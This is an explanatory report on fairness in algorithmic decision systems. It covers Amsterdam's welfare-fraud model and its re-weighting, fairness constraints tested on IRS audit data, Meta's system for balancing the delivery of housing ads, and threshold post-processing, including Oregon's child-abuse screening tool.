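The city chose the false positive share, which is wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group, as its main test of fairness. It did so because a needless investigation can harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency, according to Lighthouse Reports' audit of the system, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

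Equalizing the chosen measure, the false positive share, would put a heavier burden on honest people in the group with more errors. This share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of honest people in the group. For a false positive share of 16% in both groups, the benefits office would have to wrongly flag 23% of honest applicants in A but only 18% in B.

### Consulting the people it would score

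In the fall of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age. But the council was still opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

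This objection has some force. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 70% of fraud but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, only about one in ten of its flags will be correct. But Smart Check looked for any significant error, and honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud, so 3% is too low a base rate for judging it.

The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The elected city council heard about it only in the month when officials planned to start the pilot. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, later called the Participation Council's contribution "valuable input". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal.

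Consultation in Amsterdam changed some of the model's inputs but gave the people affected no say in whether the city should use it. It did raise questions that a bias test can't answer. Advocates for welfare recipients thought the city should deal with rising living costs and paperwork first. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

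### The first model and its correction

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (one minus precision) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
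| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were not worth investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so Dutch applicants fared worse by the false discovery rate.

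The city also found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. It ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To save the project, the city re-weighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. The changes went in the same directions as those in the benefits office, with non-Western applicants in the place of group A:

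| Past case | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Higher weight | Lower weight |
| Not worth investigating | Lower weight | Higher weight |

On test data, re-weighting nearly removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and made Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

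But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the theorems, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow two gaps at once, although re-weighting Smart Check's training data did not.

Re-weighting also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and people without children. Among people who should not have been flagged, the parents were already more likely to be flagged. The city had corrected only for nationality, and a spokesperson later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. A plausible explanation is that re-weighting changes how much every input matters. If errors by Western applicants count for more, the model gives higher scores for whatever those applicants have in common, which may include features of family life.

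De Zwart had warned the city about a related problem. A model that was fair to migrants overall, he wrote, could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. In principle, the city could have balanced more characteristics, but each additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of weights. Nationality, sex, parenthood and the label give 16 combinations, with an average of about 210 of the 3,400 past cases in each. Five characteristics and the label give 64 combinations, with an average of 53 cases in each, and the rarest would have far fewer.

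### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the re-weighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, from April to August according to Open Research Amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer. The share of flagged applications that proved worth investigating was about the same as before.

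Accounts differ on how closely the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible. The register entry may explain the difference, since it describes an enforcement employee checking each application after the model had flagged it, not independently screening every case. If the pilot worked this way, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on their results from an earlier period.

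### Why the correction did not carry over

The easiest failure to explain is that the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates risk. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% risk in a population where half the cases were worth investigating. If the true share were 7% and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a risk of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, given the large number of false positives relative to false negatives, and that the city could easily have raised it.

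The earlier tests could hardly have revealed this, because the test cases were about as unrepresentative as the training cases. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were not worth investigating. By that calculation, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants used to test the first model were worth investigating.

A low threshold may have helped change the direction of the bias, since a threshold can affect groups unequally, as in Rotterdam. But it does not by itself explain the change, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to account for than the extra flags.

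Subjective labels are another possible cause, but biased training labels alone can't explain the change. The model showed bias against women and Dutch nationals in the pilot, as the caseworkers had, but the first model learned from the same labels and showed bias against men and non-Dutch nationals. The judgments made during the pilot could matter too. An application counted as a false positive if an employee decided it did not merit investigation. If employees cleared women more readily than men on the same evidence, the model would appear biased against women.

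The weights cannot be the whole explanation either. On the test data, the re-weighted model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike but was still biased against men. In the pilot, the same model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Something other than the weights must have caused the change, whether differences in the applicants, differences in the reviewers' judgments or chance.

Chance could plausibly explain the difference in a pilot of this size. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so there might be no real difference. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of error of 4.6 points, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. The margins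 would have been far wider for smaller groups, such as migrant women with children.

The applicants may also have changed. The first test included applications made under pandemic restrictions, and the people who applied in the summer of 2023 could well have had different incomes and living arrangements. Re-weighting past cases does not protect against this kind of change, known as distribution shift.

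The evidence thus suggests that a poorly chosen threshold caused the extra flags, but it does not show whether changed applicants, inconsistent judgments or chance caused the reversal. If the unweighted model, run on the pilot applications, was also biased against women and Dutch nationals, the weights would not be the cause. Lighthouse Reports obtained totals by group for both versions of the model and for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, but still found it difficult to explain the worse performance.

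Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and the results for the re-weighted model did not exactly match those in the city's bias report, though the overall findings were similar.

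The city could have learned much of this without putting applicants at risk. It could have run the re-weighted model on new applications without using its results, while caseworkers continued to screen applicants. Reviewers who did not know the scores could then have judged a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases to find the real base rate and the error rates for each group.

### The dispute over stopping

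Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but cautioned that the total was uncertain because existing staff had done much of the work.

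De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. He conceded that the city could not rule out that Smart Check discriminated. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objected that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

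These are good arguments for further testing, but weak ones for continuing to act on the model's flags. Smart Check flagged more people for investigation without being more precise, so it would have placed an extra burden on applicants even if it had treated every group alike. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money spent on Smart Check could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents.

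Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. The city has done less to correct that process than it did to correct the model. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Amsterdam listed its safeguards against bias in handling applications. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. A second reader may catch individual mistakes but is less likely to notice a bias that colleagues share. The draft also describes a check on the final decision, which comes after the applicant has already been investigated. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process as well, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

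## Fairness constraints: tax-audit models and Meta's housing ads

A fairness constraint lets developers decide before training how large a gap between groups they will accept, and the software then looks for the most accurate model within that limit. Developers who use re-weighting instead set the weights before training and find out afterwards how large a gap remains. Researchers tested fairness constraints on US tax-audit data, with poor results. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has enforced a similar limit on live housing ads since 2023. The limit narrowed the gaps, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money.

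### Limiting the gap

The constrained problem has an objective and a limit:

minimize loss(h), subject to gap(h) ≤ ε

Here h is a candidate model, the loss measures its mistakes, and ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the developers allow. Demographic parity limits the gap in flag rates, while equalized odds limits the gaps in both error rates.

The invented benefits office flags 35% of group A and 25% of group B. Suppose it considers one missed error as bad as four wrong flags. Its model misses 120 errors and makes 320 wrong flags, so its loss is 4 × 120 + 320 = 800. With this weighting, an application is worth flagging only if its risk of containing an error is above 20%.

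To narrow the gap without changing the total number of flags, the office has to drop the least risky flagged applications in A and add the riskiest unflagged ones in B. Suppose the first 25 it drops have an average risk of 22% and the first 25 it adds average 18%. For the next 25 of each, the averages are 26% and 14%.

| Largest gap allowed (ε) | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Errors found | Wrong flags | Loss |
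|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 250 | 280 | 320 | 800 |
| 5 points | 325 | 275 | 279 | 321 | 805 |
| 0 points | 300 | 300 | 276 | 324 | 820 |

Closing the first five points adds 5 to the loss, and closing the last five adds 15, because the office has to pass over riskier applications in A and check safer ones in B. For this reason, reducing a gap slightly often adds little to the loss, but eliminating it can add a lot.

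Tightening this limit also makes the model's error rates unequal, because a constraint controls only the gap that developers specify. By the time the flag rates are equal, the false positive rate has fallen from 20% to 15% in A and risen from 20% to 25% in B.

### Turning the limit into a price

Most training software can minimize a single number but cannot enforce a separate limit. The standard solution is to combine the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

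L(h, λ) = loss(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε)

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of gap above the limit. When λ is zero, the gap doesn't affect which model the software selects. As λ rises, models with a large gap are penalized more heavily, until the best choice just meets the limit. Raising λ further would sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily.

Suppose the benefits office's loss is an average over all 2,000 applicants. One more flag in A widens the gap by 1/1,000, while one wrong flag adds only 1/2,000 to the average loss. A penalty weight of 0.1 on the gap therefore adds the equivalent of 0.2 wrong flags to the loss from each flag in A, and subtracts the same amount for each flag in B. The office should now flag an application from A only if its risk is above 24%, and one from B only if its risk is above 16%, which reduces the gap to five points. At a penalty weight of 0.2, the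 thresholds move to 28% and 12%, and the gap closes.

A model that receives each applicant's group as an input can apply the two thresholds directly. A model without that input must approximate them through other inputs, such as by lowering the scores of everyone on a short lease. That also lowers the scores of group B members on short leases, so narrowing the gap by the same amount generally reduces accuracy more.

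### The reductions method

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed how to find the right penalties for violating fairness constraints with ordinary training software. Their method reduces the constrained problem to a series of normal training runs, which they describe as a repeated game between two players, both of them procedures in the same program.

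In each round, one player sets a penalty weight for every constraint, and the other, the learner, trains the model with the lowest total of loss and weighted violations. The first player then measures the model's gaps, raises the weights on the constraints the model violates and lowers the others. The weights depend exponentially on accumulated violations, so a persistent gap soon carries a very large penalty, up to a fixed cap on the total weight. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching from its average choice.

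Every round is a form of re-weighting. The penalties determine the weight of each training example, and a high enough penalty reverses the example's label. Kamiran and Calders calculate their weights once, from the counts of group and label, whereas this method updates the weights each round based on the measured gaps.

The result is a randomized classifier, which decides each new case using a model drawn at random from the earlier rounds. It can achieve trade-offs that no single model can. If one model has a gap of ten points and another has none, choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected gap of five points.

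Randomness is awkward for a public agency, because two identical claims can get different results and the only explanation is chance. *FIFA* (2022), which presents a way to make fairness carry over better to new data, points out that randomness also requires the program to store all the intermediate models, which is difficult if they are large.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a second version, grid search, which tries a range of penalties for violating the fairness constraints and keeps the single model with the best trade-off. With two groups and demographic parity, it varies only one number. With four groups, it would have to vary three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they found took too much computation to be practical.

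The method requires data on people's groups during training but not when the model is in use. It can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds, but not calibration or equal precision, because those depend on which people the model flags, and that changes in every round. If developers impose fairness definitions that contradict one another, the method's guarantees become meaningless.

The exact wording of a limit also matters. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods of this kind, warns about this. The benefits office flags 30% of all applicants, and each group's rate is five points from that average, so its original model would pass a five-point limit unchanged.

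### Penalty terms and adversarial training

Developers can also add a penalty term, a fixed multiple of the gap, to the loss instead of setting a limit. They then accept whatever gap remains after training. In the benefits office, a multiple of 0.1 leaves a gap of five points, but the same multiple might leave two or eight on another year's data.

In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict people's group from the first model's output. The software adjusts the first model to predict well while making the second one fail. This can remove complicated traces of group membership, but again the developers do not know in advance how large a gap will remain.

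In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) favor hard constraints. They draw on an argument by Cotter and colleagues that practitioners find it easier to state one limit for each goal than to choose penalty weights, which may need to change with the dataset. A stated limit is also easier for outsiders to understand. An agency can publish "at most five points", while a penalty weight of 0.1 would mean little to a claimant.

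But hard constraints make training more difficult, especially for deep neural networks. Flag rates change in jumps because a slight adjustment to a network usually changes no decisions. The usual training methods therefore cannot determine which way to adjust it. Kliachkin and colleagues instead limit differences in the groups' average loss, which changes smoothly, but equal average losses do not guarantee equal flag rates. Even for such smooth constraints, they found no existing algorithm with proven guarantees for neural networks in general.

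Exact optimization methods can prove that a model meets its constraints and that no better model exists within its class. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, consider these proofs a major advantage over trial-and-error training, although the methods are still hard to scale to large problems.

### Why a constraint can fail on new cases

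The software can check a constraint only on its training data. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for most common types of model, the violation on new cases shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in a group. A group with 100 examples therefore has about ten times the uncertainty of one with 10,000. For equalized odds, the relevant number is smaller, since it counts only people in the group who share the same label.

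In the benefits office, only 100 applications from B contain an error, so if the office required false negative rates within one percentage point of each other, the software would mostly be fitting noise.

Checking an equalized-odds constraint on the training data can be almost worthless when the model is very flexible. A model that has memorized its training cases makes hardly any mistakes on them in any group, so it meets the constraint automatically. Its error rates on new people may still differ greatly between groups.

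The mathematical guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, which was doubtful in Amsterdam. It covers only the decisions that the developers constrained, so an agency that uses the model in a different way loses the protection, as happened in the tests on tax audits.

### Constraints on tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has used statistical models since the 1970s to help choose which tax returns to audit. For *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues worked with the agency to test newer methods. They used about 71,900 audits between 2010 and 2014 in which examiners checked randomly selected returns line by line. This random sample avoids the selective labels of ordinary audits, but it may understate evasion by high-income people.

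The researchers trained their models on three quarters of this data and tested them on the rest. The label was whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200. They ranked taxpayers by the model's score and simulated audits of the top 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years. That rate is equivalent to 1.125 million audits nationwide.

They divided taxpayers into ten equal groups by reported income, which is not a protected characteristic. They were concerned with vertical equity, the principle that a tax system should account appropriately for differences in people's circumstances. In the random audits, people with higher incomes were more likely to have understated their tax, and the top tenth understated it by the largest amounts. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 more often than any higher income group.

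More accurate prediction made this mismatch worse. A random forest was much better than a simple linear model at picking out returns with errors, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that errors by high earners are harder to predict with confidence. A model that ranks people by the chance of an error will put someone with a 95% chance of owing $300 above someone with a 60% chance of owing $50,000.

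They then used the reductions method to train forests with three different constraints across the income groups.

| Approach | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found no significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, no constraint | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest, equal flag rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
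| Random forest, equal shares of errors found | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Random forest, equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Random forest, audit rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| Random forest that predicts the amount of unpaid tax | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

Equalized odds cut revenue by more than four fifths and nearly quadrupled the share of pointless audits. Equalized odds and the constraint on the share of errors found both moved some audits away from low- and middle-income taxpayers, but both models still audited the highest earners less than a selection based on the true amounts owed would have.

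The constraints also failed to produce the equality they were meant to enforce. On the training data, the forest with equal flag rates flagged between 35% and 37% of every income group. But the IRS can audit fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged. When the researchers took only the highest scores, this forest selected almost nobody with an income above $47,000, because the constraint had limited how many people it flagged in each group but not how high they ranked.

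The forest constrained to find equal shares of errors had a similar problem. On the training data, it caught between 98% and 99.6% of the errors in each income group. Among the test returns it selected for audit, the share ranged from 0.9% to 2.6% across the groups, almost a threefold difference. The near-perfect training figures suggest that the forest had largely memorized those cases, which would have left the constraint with little to correct.

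Black and colleagues do not fully explain the loss of revenue. They trained the constrained forests on a sample of 100,000 records because a single model took over 48 hours to train on larger data. The smaller sample did not cause the loss, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size found slightly more revenue than the original. A likelier reason is that the reductions method produces yes-or-no flags and does nothing to keep the ranking among flagged people accurate.

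Setting a different threshold for each income group after training didn't help either. For two of the three definitions of fairness, it left the pattern of audits unchanged, because moving a threshold mostly affects borderline cases and the IRS audits only the clearest cases.

### Constraining the audits or changing the target

A constraint on the final list of audits worked much better. Black and colleagues took the ordinary forest's scores and chose the best list on which no income group had a lower audit rate than the group below it. The constraint cost only $50 million of the $3.05 billion and raised the share of pointless audits by half a percentage point. An agency that can check only a fixed number of cases should therefore apply its fairness constraint to the cases it will check.

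The list still satisfied the rule, but only minimally. Every income decile from the fourth up had the same audit rate, although high earners owed far more.

Training a random forest to predict the amount of unpaid tax, instead of the chance of an error, improved both revenue and the distribution of audits without a fairness constraint. This forest found more than three times as much unpaid tax as the one that predicted the chance of an error, and its audit rate rose with income across almost the whole income range. But it would also have audited about 262,000 people with no significant error, compared with 39,000 for the other forest. Most of the 262,000 would have had higher incomes. An agency has to decide whether a fairer distribution justifies more mistaken audits.

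The audits chosen by predicted amount would have cost about $500 million, compared with $80 million for those chosen by the likelihood of an error. When the researchers capped spending at $125 million, roughly the average for those years, choosing audits by predicted amount found $2.2 billion, while choosing them by the likelihood of an error found $3.7 billion.

The audits with the best return per dollar found about $21 billion under the same cap, but nearly all of them were of people with low incomes. Auditing someone in the top tenth of earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit. The gap is partly due to the agency's policy of auditing many low-income people by mail and treating a failure to reply as an admission. A fairness constraint on the model would not change that policy.

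The study was a simulation, and the researchers did not have the IRS's actual models. Its results are strong evidence against applying standard constraints to a model's flags when an agency will act on only a tiny fraction of them. They are less relevant to a benefits office that investigates everyone above a threshold.

### Meta's settlement and its measure of fairness

Meta's system applies a fairness constraint to live decisions. A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides who within it sees the ad. The software favors people it predicts will respond, which can skew an ad toward one race or sex even if the landlord's targeting was neutral.

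In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its housing-ad algorithms relied partly on characteristics the law protects. They settled within a week, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time. It also agreed to drop one of its targeting tools for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

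The system compares two sets of percentages. The eligible ratio is each group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the target audience over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times that Meta showed this particular ad. Meta calls the gap between them variance, which here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

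If men and women each make up half of the eligible views but men receive only 40% of the ad's views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Like demographic parity, the measure does not account for who would want the home. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

To correct a gap, Meta changes the ad's chances in the automatic auction that it holds for each advertising slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

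total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose a landlord's bid is $10, the estimated chance of a click is 2% and the quality score adds $0.05, for a total of $0.25. A rival ad with a total of $0.30 would win. If the system multiplies the landlord's bid by 1.5, the landlord's total rises to $0.35 and the user sees the housing ad.

A machine-learning component adjusts the bid up or down through a multiplier, based on the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the user. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex, though the summary may contain proxies for them. The multiplier works much like the penalty for violating a constraint in the reductions method, except that Meta keeps adjusting it while the ad runs. The system can therefore respond to later changes in the audience, which a constraint applied only in training cannot do.

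### Targets and reported compliance

The settlement does not require every ad to stay within the limit. It sets the share of housing ads that must do so in each four-month period:

| Variance limit | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

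Almost a fifth of housing ads can therefore exceed the 10% limit for race without breaching the agreement.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance. In its report on the first period, Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing ad separately for sex and for estimated race. In July 2023, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Guidehouse had verified that the system met the agreed standards. Guidehouse had issued five reports by October 2024.

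This is more outside checking than most government systems receive, but it has limits. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. The firm works from totals that Meta supplies, runs no test ads and gets no information on costs, so it can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic more easily than errors in the underlying data.

Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets. Variance counts how often people see an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance from an equal split would be zero.

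The targets also give every ad the same weight, however large its audience. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet its 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has done this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small ads.

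### What the system costs advertisers and users

To test the system from outside, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a $20 budget and a 24-hour run. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which turns the system on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad without that label. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and their audiences came from North Carolina voter records.

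The system reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in every test, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads without the system.

The improvement may look somewhat larger than it was. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. Measuring those ads against their own average favors the system.

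The comparison of reach and cost does not depend on that estimate. With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The correction therefore disadvantaged both advertisers with a fixed budget and the people who never saw their ads.

The system sometimes narrowed the gap without showing the ad to more people in the underserved group. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, which the researchers expected to go mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In one test, 268 fewer Black users and 36 fewer white users saw the ad. For a rental ad, this leveling down would mean fewer people in both groups learning about the home.

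Such losses may not be necessary. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests, these campaigns reached more people in every group than a single ad with Meta's system. An equal budget does not guarantee equal views, since some groups cost more to reach. Landlords could not easily split their budgets this way themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

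In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) suggests that the platform rely less on its predictions of relevance and ask users which housing, job and credit ads they want to see. This would address one source of the skew, though stated preferences might also differ between groups.

### Voluntary use and the end of the settlement

Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, but the settlement's targets cover only housing. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad three times under each label. Without the system, Black users accounted for 60–65% of views. Their share was 43–44% under the housing label, close to the estimated target of 42%, but 55–60% under the job and credit labels, where the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. The results suggest that Meta applied a looser limit to job and credit ads, for which no court required one,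 though one product is a small basis for judging two categories of ads.

The difference matters more now that the settlement's original term has ended. In January 2023 the Justice Department said court oversight and regular review would last through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the housing targets since then. Unless the court or the parties extended the agreement, housing ads, like job and credit ads, now have no binding target and no required reviewer to report a wider gap.

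## Adjusting scores and thresholds: Oregon child welfare and UK police face searches

An agency that cannot retrain a model, perhaps because it bought the model from a supplier, can still change how it uses the scores, which is called post-processing. It can set a different threshold for each group or move a single threshold for everyone. The invented benefits office set different thresholds, flagging members of A above a 24% risk and members of B above 16%. Oregon also set group thresholds, on a tool that scored reports of child abuse. British police chiefs raised a single threshold for all face searches, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

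### Choosing thresholds from ROC curves

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to reach equalized odds by post-processing. They start from each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots a score's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis at every possible threshold. In the benefits office, the true positive rate is the share of real errors found. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. The better the score, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner.

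Suppose the benefits office adopts a new score from 0 to 100 that predicts errors better in group A than in group B. Here are four points from each group's curve:

| Threshold | Errors found in A | Honest people flagged in A | Errors found in B | Honest people flagged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| 60 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% | 65% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 70% | 80% | 45% |

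With a threshold of 60 for everyone, both error rates differ between the groups. Separate thresholds can equalize either one. With a threshold of 40 for B and one between 40 and 60 for A, the office can flag 25% of honest applicants in each group, while finding 65% of the errors in B and about 75% of those in A. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for a requirement like this, which equalizes only one error rate. Their main example is lending, where people who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one. In a benefits check, honest applicants should be equally likely to avoid being flagged.

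Equalizing both rates is harder because both groups must then be at the same point on the graph. Two fixed thresholds can do this only where the curves meet. In this example, A's curve is above B's everywhere except at the two ends, where the office flags nobody or everybody.

The office can solve this by making some decisions about A at random. It tosses a coin for each applicant in A and applies a threshold of 80 for heads and 40 for tails. On average it finds (45% + 85%)/2 = 65% of the errors in A and flags (5% + 45%)/2 = 25% of the honest applicants, the same rates as for B at a threshold of 40. The coin affects only applicants who score between 40 and 80, because the office always flags those above 80 and never flags those below 40.

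By changing the two thresholds and the odds of the coin, the office can reach any point between A's curve and the diagonal line that represents guessing, and it can do the same for B. The points available to both groups are therefore those under both curves, and the best of them are on the lower curve.

### What the method costs and what it needs

In the example, equalized odds makes the decisions about A worse without improving those about B. The coin toss finds 195 of the 300 errors in A and wrongly flags 175 honest people. A fixed threshold that wrongly flagged the same number could find about 225 errors. An applicant in A with a score of 45 may also face a check while another with a score of 75 does not.

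Under this adjustment, the group with the worst predictions limits the results for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on that group. The incentive is real for a bank, which loses money on bad predictions, but probably weaker for a public agency, whose staff don't bear the loss.

They also proved that correcting a model after training can work as well as building fairness into the training. If a score is the best possible prediction from the available data, including each person's group, the best equalized-odds rule can be built from that score and the group alone. If another score's true and false positive rates are within one percentage point of the ideal score's in each group and at every threshold, using it instead raises the share of wrong decisions by at most 2.8 percentage points.

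To choose the thresholds, an agency needs past cases with scores, groups and true outcomes. For each new case, it needs only the score and the person's group. Re-weighting and the reductions method do not need the group for new cases. DWP could not have used the threshold method on most characteristics because too few of its flagged claimants had answered the equality questions. Using race or sex in this way may also be unlawful.

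Another limitation is that an agency cannot tell from scores, groups and outcomes alone why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which these statistics are identical. In one, the score partly relies on a trait such as the languages a person speaks at home, which indicates the person's group but has no other connection to the outcome. In the other, the score relies only on income, which directly affects whether people repay loans and differs between groups. The same adjustment would remove profiling in the first situation but, in the second, would treat people with equal incomes differently because of their group. To tell which situation it is in, an agency has to know what its inputs mean.

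### How Oregon scored reports of abuse

Staff at Oregon's child-abuse hotlines sent 51% of 85,974 reports for investigation in 2018, up from 43% of 67,466 in 2012. In a November 2019 report, Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) argued that screening could be more accurate. Within two years, 13% of the reports that staff had sent for investigation led to a child's removal from home, compared with 8% of those they had closed.

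The department responded with the Safety at Screening Tool, which it modeled on one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Eleven screeners began using it in December 2018. By July 2019 about 90% of screeners were using it, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

The tool made two predictions about each child in a report. The first was the chance that the child would leave home for foster or other substitute care within two years if staff investigated. The second was the chance that staff would investigate a later report about the child within two years if they closed this one. The developers trained the first model on reports that staff had investigated and the second on reports they had closed, because an investigation can change what happens to a family. This reduces the problem of selective labels but does not remove it, because the first model learned only from investigated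 families yet scored every new report.

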